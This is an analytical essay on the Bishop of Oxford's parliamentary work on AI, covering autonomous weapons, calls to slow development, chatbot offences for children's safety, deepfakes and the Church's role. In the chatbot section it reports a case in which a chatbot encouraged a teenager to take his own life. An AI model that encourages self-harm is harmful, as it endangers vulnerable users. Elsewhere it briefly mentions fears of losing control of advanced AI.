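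On 5 June, in a debate on AI and society led by the Archbishop of Canterbury, Croft said that AI development "needs the brake as well as the accelerator". He credited the remark to a founder of the AI company Anthropic, who had made it the night before. According to Church in Parliament, his requests that day concerned employment, a wider public conversation, and new public institutions modelled on the BBC, and did not yet include a specific proposal to slow development.

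### Autonomous weapons

Weapons were the exception to Croft's early patience. In the August 2017 post he pointed out that sentry guns able to act on their own already existed in South Korea, and that 116 founders and leaders of robotics companies had just asked the United Nations to prevent an arms race. While the Select Committee on AI was considering its evidence, he wrote that military AI needed "very careful international debate and global restraint". In April 2018 he called autonomous weapons "a present reality and a future prospect". It is therefore odd that he put killer robots a generation away in his speech that November.

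In that April post he also called the UK's position "at best, ambiguous", because its definitions differed from other countries'. The Ministry of Defence used "autonomous" only for machines that could understand the intent behind an order, which no existing weapon could do. Most other governments used it for weapons that pick and attack targets without a person deciding. Under the British definition, ministers could truthfully promise never to build autonomous weapons while developing systems that their allies would call autonomous.

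Four years later, in May 2022, he wanted a treaty and said that the time had come for the United Nations "to limit the deployment of killer robots of all kinds". He hoped that the UK would take a leading role in limiting research as well, and asked the Lords to set up a select committee. The House appointed one in January 2023, chaired by Lord Lisvane, though the timing alone does not prove that Croft brought it about. In December 2023 the committee asked ministers to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons and to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. The government replied in early 2024 that it did not intend to adopt a definition, so the ambiguity that Croft had criticised in 2018 remained.

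His 2022 request foreshadowed what he later said about AI in general. He was asking states to agree to hold back research on a technology that was not yet mature.

### The last Lords speech

Croft made his final speech on Thursday 23 July 2026, in a debate on digital policy and national sovereignty called by Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer and campaigner for children's rights online. (The speakers' list from Lords Whips (2026) gives this date; the Diocese of Oxford's *Diocese gathers for Bishop Steven’s farewell service* gives 24 July.) Digital sovereignty has no agreed definition. In a briefing for the debate, House of Lords Library (2026) described it as a state's capacity to govern, on its own terms, the rules, standards, infrastructure and data flows of the digital economy on its territory.

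The full text is in the Diocese of Oxford's *Bishop's last speech in House of Lords*. Croft began with the new Prime Minister's promise to restore stability and named technology as one of the forces undermining stability. He argued that the risks of AI came partly from its accelerating speed, which was "almost entirely driven by commercial factors". Developing AI takes enormous investment, and investors want very large returns very quickly. The acceleration therefore came from how companies fund AI, and people could change it.

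He then argued that the speed of AI development gives the public no time to build trust. Debate falls behind what companies have already released, and the institutions that steady a society weaken. Old jobs disappear before new ones grow, and councils, industry and governments cannot develop the skills to cope. In these ways, he said, speed might "undermine the very benefits that change brings".

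Croft's argument about trust and institutions is the oldest part of his case. During the 2017 inquiry, he wrote that the development of genetically modified food stopped because public confidence did not keep pace with the science. The argument also depends less on forecasts than the rest of his case does. If he is right, there is reason to slow down even if AGI is 25 years away.

Croft told the House that a slowdown could come from only two sources. Each nation could assert its sovereignty by judging every new development and investment against a clear and ethical standard, and states could act together. He asked ministers what they were doing to make clear the UK's "willingness to slow development to a manageable pace" and to form a coalition. He closed by saying that AI could serve the common good "only if Governments remain sovereign".

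Croft was right that the UK had no such standard. The Lords Library also found that the UK had "not pursued an explicit strategy" of digital sovereignty, and had instead built up capacity in areas such as AI while working with other countries. His claim about commercial motives is weaker, because governments are also speeding up development. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister had told the Lords on 16 June that the UK was putting £1.6 billion into its own AI capabilities, and cited this as proof that the government took AI sovereignty seriously. Ministers used "sovereignty" to mean having more British AI, while Croft meant the power to refuse or delay AI. A government can pursue both, but investing in British AI gives it a stake in faster development.

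He also did not say what pace would be manageable, or whether a limit would cover systems according to the computing power used to train them or according to what they can do. Nor did he say who would carry out inspections, what the penalties would be, or what Britain should do if its rivals carried on. He could not have covered every detail in one short contribution to a debate with some 20 speakers, but the last omission affects his argument because the UK has little direct control over the companies concerned. The Lords Library cited a Forbes list of the 50 most promising private AI companies, of which 44 had their headquarters in the United States and one in Britain.

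Events that year showed that states can restrain AI companies, and that the United States can do it most easily. The US government temporarily placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over fears about what they could do. Britain could limit what companies sell or use on its own territory, but even that risks retaliation. The Library noted reports that Washington had sought changes to the Online Safety Act in trade talks. Slowing AI development would therefore depend mostly on the coalition, the one of Croft's two routes that he said less about.

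In *Digital and Technology Policy*, Lord Holmes told peers in the same debate that no nation, "not even the United States of America, nor China", controls every layer of its own technology, and that none needs to. He wanted the government to choose one definition of sovereignty and decide which dependencies it would tolerate. Croft had allowed that there were "no absolutes", so their views on sovereignty were similar, but Holmes proposed an AI Bill covering the whole economy and did not call for slower development. Christian Today's *Government must have ultimate control over AI, not tech companies, says bishop* reported Croft's remarks on sovereignty and co-operation between states but left out his request that the UK be willing to slow down.

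### The government's case for regulating at the point of use

The government's answer to demands like Croft's was that AI is best regulated at the point of use. The medicines regulator deals with AI in medical devices and the Information Commissioner with AI that handles personal data, but no single law governs the making of AI models. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister listed to answer Croft's last speech, had made this case on 26 January 2026, when Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked about regulating superintelligence. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records her saying that AI is a general-purpose technology, so the "vast majority" of it should be regulated where people use it. Ministers would legislate where they saw evidence of a gap.

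Croft had argued for something similar in 2020 and 2022, so he could hardly object to much of this. A regulator that understands hospitals is better placed than a general AI office to judge a diagnostic tool. Some Conservatives also supported this approach. Lord Harper, a minister in the previous government, opposed a single AI regulator and told peers on 4 June 2026 that existing regulators should apply common principles and weigh them against their duties on growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

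Regulating the use of AI works less well for the danger Croft raised in May. If a company loses control of a very capable system while building or testing it, the harm comes before there is any use to regulate. Hunt made this point in January, saying that developers did not know what the outcome would be and that nothing currently stood in their way. Lord Clement-Jones reminded the minister that Labour's manifesto had promised "binding regulation" on the companies developing the most powerful models. Eighteen months after the election, he said, there was neither a draft law nor a consultation. The minister replied that ministers did not speculate about future legislation.

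For advanced systems the government relied on the AI Security Institute, a state body that tests leading models and studies their risks. Lloyd said that the institute was tracking abilities that would "test the limits of human control" and passing its findings to regulators. In June a minister told the Lords that it had been one of only a handful of organisations able to examine Mythos and Fable before their release. But Hunt argued for controls by quoting the institute's own warning that the worst case was a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". Ministers said that the institute finds problems and gives advice, but did not claim that it could stop a company from training or releasing a model. After a reorganisation of Whitehall, the office responsible for the institute was also meant to increase the use of technology across government. In July Holmes said he doubted that the same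 people should test a product and promote it.

Other peers worried more that AI would move too slowly than too fast. In the May debate Lord Markham, a Conservative, warned of "the dire consequences of being stuck in the AI slow lane", where Britain would miss a chance to raise productivity and free people from dull work. He too complained that there was no AI Bill, so he was not asking for less government. Ministers also emphasised growth. According to Westminster Brief, one told the Lords on 16 July, a week before Croft's last speech, that a "regulation for growth Bill" would help the country seize the opportunities of AI.

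In January, Lord Browne of Ladyton had questioned whether rules and growth were opposed, suggesting that a lack of regulation can hold back innovation when companies expect tighter rules later. Croft's argument about public trust supports a similar view. But it is a stronger argument for good rules than for a slowdown. A country that slowed down alone could lose out and still face risks from systems built elsewhere.

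Viscount Camrose, by then in opposition, argued in January that because people can do AI research almost anywhere, any regulation of superintelligence "is going to have to be global". Lloyd answered that the UK was co-ordinating an international network on the science of testing advanced AI. In June, according to Westminster Brief, a minister also cited the AI summits, the G7, the United Nations and partnerships with other countries' security institutes. Croft's coalition might one day use these arrangements to meet and to check that its members kept their word. Ministers presented them as ways to make AI secure and trustworthy, and did not propose using them to slow its development.

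## Human dignity, work, children and the Church's voice in AI policy

Croft thought the ethical questions about AI all led back to what it means to be "a fully human person in a flourishing society", as he put it in a post for the Diocese of Oxford. His answer was Christian, and he based much of what he asked of ministers on it. He set it out most fully in two addresses to his diocesan synod, in June 2023 and June 2025.

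### Three doctrines and what he drew from them

In the 2023 address, published by the Diocese of Oxford, Croft began with Genesis 1, where God makes human beings in his own image. On this view, a person's worth is a gift from God and does not depend on intelligence or usefulness, so a machine that outperforms people does not diminish it. He concluded that Christians should object when technology strips people of creativity and meaningful work, undermines democracy, or decides who lives and dies in war. A non-believer can reach the same conclusions from the idea that all people have equal worth, which also underlies human rights law. Croft's doctrine explains where that worth comes from, while secular accounts often take it as their starting point.

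Croft knew of no higher statement of human worth than the incarnation, the belief that God became a human being in Jesus. He concluded that "our humanity is not negotiable" and that the future should not be one of unlimited enhancement and automation. He also wanted governments to play a strong part in regulation, and people to work alongside AI in medicine, policing and schools.

Croft's resistance to enhancement relies much more on theology than his support for regulation does. A Christian could believe in the incarnation and still want a small state, and Croft defended regulation mainly on secular grounds, arguing that if the big companies were left in charge, power and wealth would be concentrated in an ever smaller group of "unaccountable technocrats". On enhancement, someone who sees nothing special in present human limits might welcome an implant that improved memory, provided it was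 safe and freely chosen, and the address contains little to change that person's mind.

His third doctrine was the Holy Spirit, which Christians believe leads people into truth and inspires creative work. In Exodus, for example, the Spirit fills the craftsmen who build the Israelites' portable sanctuary. Croft concluded that preserving truth was one of the highest priorities in a democracy. People can accept this without sharing his theology, since voters cannot judge a politician if they cannot tell what the politician did. He also warned that if AI took the major share of human creativity, "the spark of the divine image begins to be extinguished". This is harder to defend as it stands, because a program that writes sonnets does not stop people from writing their own. But it may stop them from earning a living by writing, which can worry believers and non-believers alike.

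The 2025 address was more practical. Croft asked churches and church schools to test every decision about technology by whether it turned them "towards the human", and to teach habits such as a regular day away from screens. He hoped congregations would become "communities of resistance" where parents could learn how to bring up children online. He also told Christians to speak up in public. According to the Diocese of Oxford, he took his list of ten areas to watch from *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's January 2025 document on AI.

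Though an Anglican, Croft often cited papal teaching. He twice recommended Pope Francis's June 2024 address to G7 leaders on AI, once in the Lords and once to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, an informal group of MPs and peers. Both times he recommended the film of Francis's arrival as well as the text. Francis had come despite ill health and greeted each leader in turn. In evidence to the group, printed by the Diocese of Oxford, Croft said the leaders were "meeting a person", not an algorithm or a set of ideas.

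### Work

In *Tough questions for technology*, Croft (2018) cited estimates that 20 to 40 per cent of jobs were at high risk of automation by the early 2030s. He expected the poorest communities, still adjusting to the loss of mining and manufacturing, to suffer most. He thought society would need radical new forms of support, such as a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) or universal basic services (which the state would provide free). He did not choose between them or discuss the cost.

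In later years he said more about work than about income. In February 2024 he introduced a motion in the General Synod, the Church's national assembly, affirming the "dignity and value of purposeful work – whether paid or unpaid". Members approved it overwhelmingly (Church of England, 2024). That July he told the Lords that more and more people worked "for and with algorithms", and that new employment laws should consider people's autonomy and creativity as well as their pay. In February 2026 he was still asking what ministers were doing to ensure "that we are not working for algorithms" (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Oxford asks about ensuring value of humanity*, 2026).

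The change of emphasis matters for policy because, if work is good in itself, losing it is a harm even when a basic income fully replaces the wage. Many secular people would agree, though others would gladly take the money and the free time. The synod's motion partly accommodated this second group by including unpaid work.

Croft spoke most fully on the subject in the Archbishop of Canterbury's debate in June 2026. He quoted Pope Leo's description of work as "a requirement of the human condition" and criticised Elon Musk for predicting the end of jobs "as if that is a good thing". He told peers that warehouses, call centres, transport, coding and entry-level professional jobs were undergoing "vast reductions". He gave no figures for these, but cited Alan Milburn's report on the rising number of young people outside education and employment.

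He also drew on a meeting in May 2025, when his diocese brought about 100 pupils from four schools to talk to 280 clergy. The pupils' biggest fears were AI and social media, ahead of the economy, the climate and war, and their most common worry was AI's effect on their careers. The group was too small to represent the country, and its fears are not evidence that jobs are disappearing, but they explain why he chose entry-level work as his subject. He asked for more investment in such jobs and a more human way of handling applications, because some young people were sending hundreds and being rejected by AI.

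Lord Markham replied that people should also ask what opportunities AI will create. A century ago nobody worked as a software engineer or a personal trainer, he said, and technology had created the wealth that pays for such jobs. He thought the jobs of 2050 might be just as hard to picture now. The historical record supports him on the total number of jobs. But jobs that appear in 2040 come too late for someone leaving school in 2026, and people learn to do senior jobs by doing junior ones. The new jobs of the past also needed people because machines could not do them, which may not be true of the jobs AI creates.

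The minister, Baroness Lloyd, described the government's early analysis of the UK evidence. According to Church in Parliament, she said that AI "may be changing patterns of hiring in some occupations", but that the trends were complex and had no single cause. A new AI and Future of Work Unit would track jobs and wages, and ministers would "act early where needed". Her evidence supports a weaker claim than Croft's. But a company that stops recruiting school-leavers makes nobody redundant, so if ministers wait for firmer evidence, several years of school-leavers may miss out before the damage is obvious.

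### Children, social media and chatbots

Croft argued most confidently about children's safety online. On 19 November 2021 he supported Baroness Kidron's Age Assurance (Minimum Standards) Bill, which would have set standards for the systems that check users' ages. He told the Lords that more than 50,000 children attended church schools in his diocese and that many were at risk without the bill. He said that children were precious "simply and completely in themselves" and not as future adults. He predicted that later generations would judge the present one as people now judge those who exploited child labour. He also argued that British rules could protect children abroad, because companies already found it cheaper to build to the strictest standard in force anywhere. The bill did not become law, and Parliament dealt with age checks in the Online Safety Act 2023 instead.

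While that Act was going through the Lords, Croft was in touch with Amanda and Stuart Stephens, whose 13-year-old son Olly was murdered by other children in Reading in 2021. Like Croft, the parents were campaigning for a stronger bill. He told his synod that social media had played "a massive part" in the murder, especially through incitement to knife crime.

Croft found a general theory of the harm in *The Anxious Generation* (2024), by the American social psychologist Jonathan Haidt. Haidt argues that smartphones, front-facing cameras and social media "rewired" childhood from about 2010 and caused a sharp rise in anxiety and self-harm. He recommends no smartphones before 14, no social media before 16, phone-free schools and far more unsupervised play. In a review published by the Diocese of Oxford, Croft wrote that he was "completely convinced", though he noted that some reviewers still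 questioned the evidence.

Researchers dispute whether smartphones cause teenagers' anxiety. Both anxiety and smartphone use rose over the same years, but unhappy teenagers may also turn to their phones more, and other things changed in those years too. Croft wrote that Haidt had demonstrated "clear causation", but the research is too contested to support so strong a claim. Some of his proposals are still reasonable despite this doubt, such as locking phones away in schools, which costs little and can be reversed later. A national age limit needs better evidence because it affects every teenager and requires age checks to enforce.

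Ministers nevertheless announced on 15 June 2026 that they would ban social media for under-16s, with the ban due to take effect in spring 2027 (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Social media to be banned for under-16s*, 2026).

By then Croft had moved on to chatbots. In March 2026 Kidron proposed a set of new offences in the Crime and Policing Bill. Under the lead amendment, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), anyone who created or supplied a chatbot that produced content promoting terrorism or real-world violence could have gone to prison for up to five years. It would also have been a crime to supply a chatbot without assessing that risk, or to release one without acting on a risk already found. Kidron told the House about Megan Garcia's son Sewell, who took his own life after a chatbot encouraged him to. She said families in such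 cases had no one to go to for help, because the regulator had no duty to take up individual complaints and the police could not treat a chatbot as a suspect.

Croft called the amendments "simply the application of the precautionary principle". He argued that nobody would release a car that was likely to hurt people, or even buy a washing machine that could cause harm in the kitchen, but companies let young children use chatbots in private with no such safeguard (Church in Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026)). The comparison works well for the duty to assess risks, which resembles safety testing, but less well for the first offence. Car makers have to meet a standard, and the law accepts that people will still die on the roads. But the first offence, as drafted, covered any chatbot that produced the banned content, however careful its maker had been.

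Croft told peers that he could not imagine how the minister could argue against the amendments. Lord Hanson, for the government, agreed about the harm but preferred a different method, a power to extend the Online Safety Act to chatbots by regulation after consultation. Hanson and Levitt (2026) had explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the Act covered chatbots that worked as search engines or let users share content with each other, but not those that answered only from their underlying model. Kidron objected that the power dealt only with illegal content and guaranteed nothing.

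The Lords passed Kidron's lead amendment by 203 votes to 148 on 18 March, and Croft voted for it (UK Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026). MPs rejected the offences on 14 April (Figueiredo, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*, 2026). Two days later Kidron asked the Lords to insist, complaining that she had met with "process, not action" (Parallel Parliament). She lost by 115 votes to 121, and Croft did not vote.

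The government's version is now law. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI in serious crimes. Section 249 requires them to report on progress by 31 December 2026, unless they have put draft regulations before Parliament by then. The law firm Stephenson Harwood pointed out in *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) that a chatbot can produce material that is dangerous to a child without being illegal, a gap that had worried Kidron. A second Act passed that April, on children's wellbeing and schools, may help to close it, because ministers can use it to restrict children's access to particular services. The new powers could lead to the rules Croft wanted, but he did not get the offences or a duty to assess risks before release.

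### Deepfakes and creative work

In 2023 Croft asked his synod how voters would know, on the night before an election, whether a picture of a politician doing something terrible was real. He used his strongest words about the fake sexualised images of real women and children that people made in January 2026 with Grok, the AI tool on the social media platform X. Ministers told Parliament that the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that tracks child abuse imagery, had reported criminal images of children as young as 11 (Parallel Parliament (2026)).

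Croft called this "truly appalling" and backed calls for X to withdraw the service and for Ofcom to investigate and enforce the law, according to Church Times' *Bishop of Oxford condemns Grok and backs ban* (2026). In a post quoted in Ducklington Church's *Grok, X and creation of deepfakes*, he wrote that such images damaged the victim's dignity and "the dignity of our society". He presented this as the view of Christians, all the major world faiths and civil society. The objection hardly needs a religious basis, since the people pictured had not consented.

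A gap in the law made it difficult to enforce. Ofcom acknowledged that it lacked sufficient powers to act against the tool, according to Stephenson Harwood. Parliament has since made it a crime to make or supply "nudification" tools and has given platforms 48 hours to take down intimate images shared without consent. A peer told the Lords in May that the Internet Watch Foundation had seen more than 3,400 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before (Church in Parliament).

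In 2025 Croft raised watermarking as a response to fakes in general, telling a minister that several countries were exploring ways to mark AI content so that people could recognise it (Parallel Parliament). Marking would not stop a determined forger, who could use a tool that adds no mark, but it would help people recognise the much larger amount of AI material made without intent to deceive. Illingworth (2026), in *The UK Government Asked 14,000 Children About AI. It Ignored Their Answer*, found that labelling was young people's most frequent request at seven events the government held in 2026. The government did not mention labelling in its response, and neither did any of the 23 peers who debated AI and children that October, three months after Croft had left.

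On creative work, Croft relied on his adviser Simon Cross. Cross argued that the first digital companies extracted facts about people, whereas generative AI uses what people write, sing and paint as "coal" for its furnace. The dispute reached Parliament in 2025, when Kidron tried to use the Data (Use and Access) Bill to make AI companies disclose whose work they had trained on. The Lords backed copyright protections four times (Decision Marketing's *Peers stand firm as data reforms ‘ping pong’ continues*), and the Commons kept removing them. On 4 June a minister warned that further resistance could bring down the entire bill (Parallel Parliament's *Commons Reason*, 2025), and the Lords gave way a week later.

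Three days later, Croft described the dispute to his synod as a battle between the creative industries and "the interests of Big Tech". Disclosure would have helped artists find out who was using their work and ask for payment. But it would not have addressed his deeper worry from 2023, because a model trained only on licensed work could still take over much of what artists do.

### The missing third voice

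Croft believed governments were making AI policy by talking to technology companies and almost nobody else. He saw a symbol of this in the public interview that Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, held with Musk at the time of the 2023 AI Safety Summit. A few days after the summit, Croft told the Lords that he had "seen no evidence of this third key voice in the room". He meant civil society, including unions, universities and churches. He thought hearing from these groups would give people confidence in "the kind of society we are building" (Church in Parliament).

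Croft overstated the case against the summit. The government had invited universities and research bodies, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, which he had worked with. His criticism is fairer on unions and faith groups.

When he returned to the subject in December 2024, Croft explained what he thought churches could add. They have members across the world, and he had just met bishops from 22 Anglican provinces, most of them in the global South. Churches also think about what work is for, and they expect people to behave badly, which he contrasted with the "naïve libertarianism" of some technology companies. There is a respectable secular argument for the same caution, the case for checks and balances: those who write rules should not assume that powerful people will use power well.

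Croft was less clear about how the third voice should be chosen. A union can claim to speak for its members on pay and conditions, but no church speaks for citizens in general, and many belong to none. He suggested that the Church could act as "a convenor and contributor". His meeting with the 100 pupils was a modest example of convening, since the clergy mainly listened. He did not propose a formal arrangement that would have obliged ministers to listen, such as a citizens' assembly or guaranteed places at future summits.

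### Bishops' votes, Christian Europe and the language of rights

The secular case against bishops in the Lords concerns their right to sit there, not Croft's work on AI. Its main point is that nobody should make law because they hold a religious office. All 26 bishops also come from the Church of England, yet they vote on laws for the whole United Kingdom, while leaders of other faiths get seats only by individual appointment.

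Croft gave a partial answer in 2017, when he told Church Times that colleagues on the Select Committee on AI had warmly welcomed him and recognised "an ethical dimension to this to which a bishop can contribute". That is a good reason to listen to a bishop, but it does not explain why he should have a vote, because Croft could have given evidence instead, as he did to the all-party group in 2024.

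The votes on chatbots show how much the bishops' seats can matter. In March nine bishops supported Kidron, who would have won comfortably without them. In April the Bishop of Southwark was the only bishop to vote, and Kidron's motion failed by six votes. On UK Parliament's figures, it would have passed by three if the nine from March had returned to support it and nobody else had changed sides. MPs could still have rejected the offences again. A supporter of the bishops might regret their absence that day, while a secularist would object that nine unelected clergy could have decided the vote.

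In 2018 Croft expected Europe, and above all the UK, to supply the ethics of AI, partly because of Europe's "strong foundation in Christian values". He was half right, since the European Union passed a broad AI Act in 2024 but Britain still has no general AI law. Christian values alone cannot explain why Europe would lead, because the United States also has a strong Christian inheritance, and Croft had ruled out Silicon Valley as a source. He also mentioned "the rights of the individual", and Europe's record of regulating business and protecting personal data probably explains more.

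He later spoke more inclusively, telling the all-party group that "all of the faith communities" had wisdom to share, although he still asked Parliament to remember where the country's values came from. Other traditions were also joining the discussion. In March 2026 the Dalai Lama met researchers from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and told them that the benefits of AI depended "on the human mind", according to the University of Oxford's *Faith meets code* (2026).

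Lord Clement-Jones offered a way for believers and non-believers to work together. Speaking as a "liberal humanist" in the June 2026 debate, he praised *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo's encyclical, for insisting that no person can be reduced to productivity or data. He said he would put this "in the language of liberal rights rather than theology", but that "the substance is identical".

Clement-Jones was right about most of the measures Croft supported. He and Croft both voted for the chatbot amendment in March, and neither had to accept the other's reasons. They are more likely to disagree where Croft described what makes a good life as well as what protections people need. A liberal can defend a person's right to refuse an implant or to look for a job, but would usually let that person decide whether to accept the implant, or whether to work at all if a basic income made it unnecessary.
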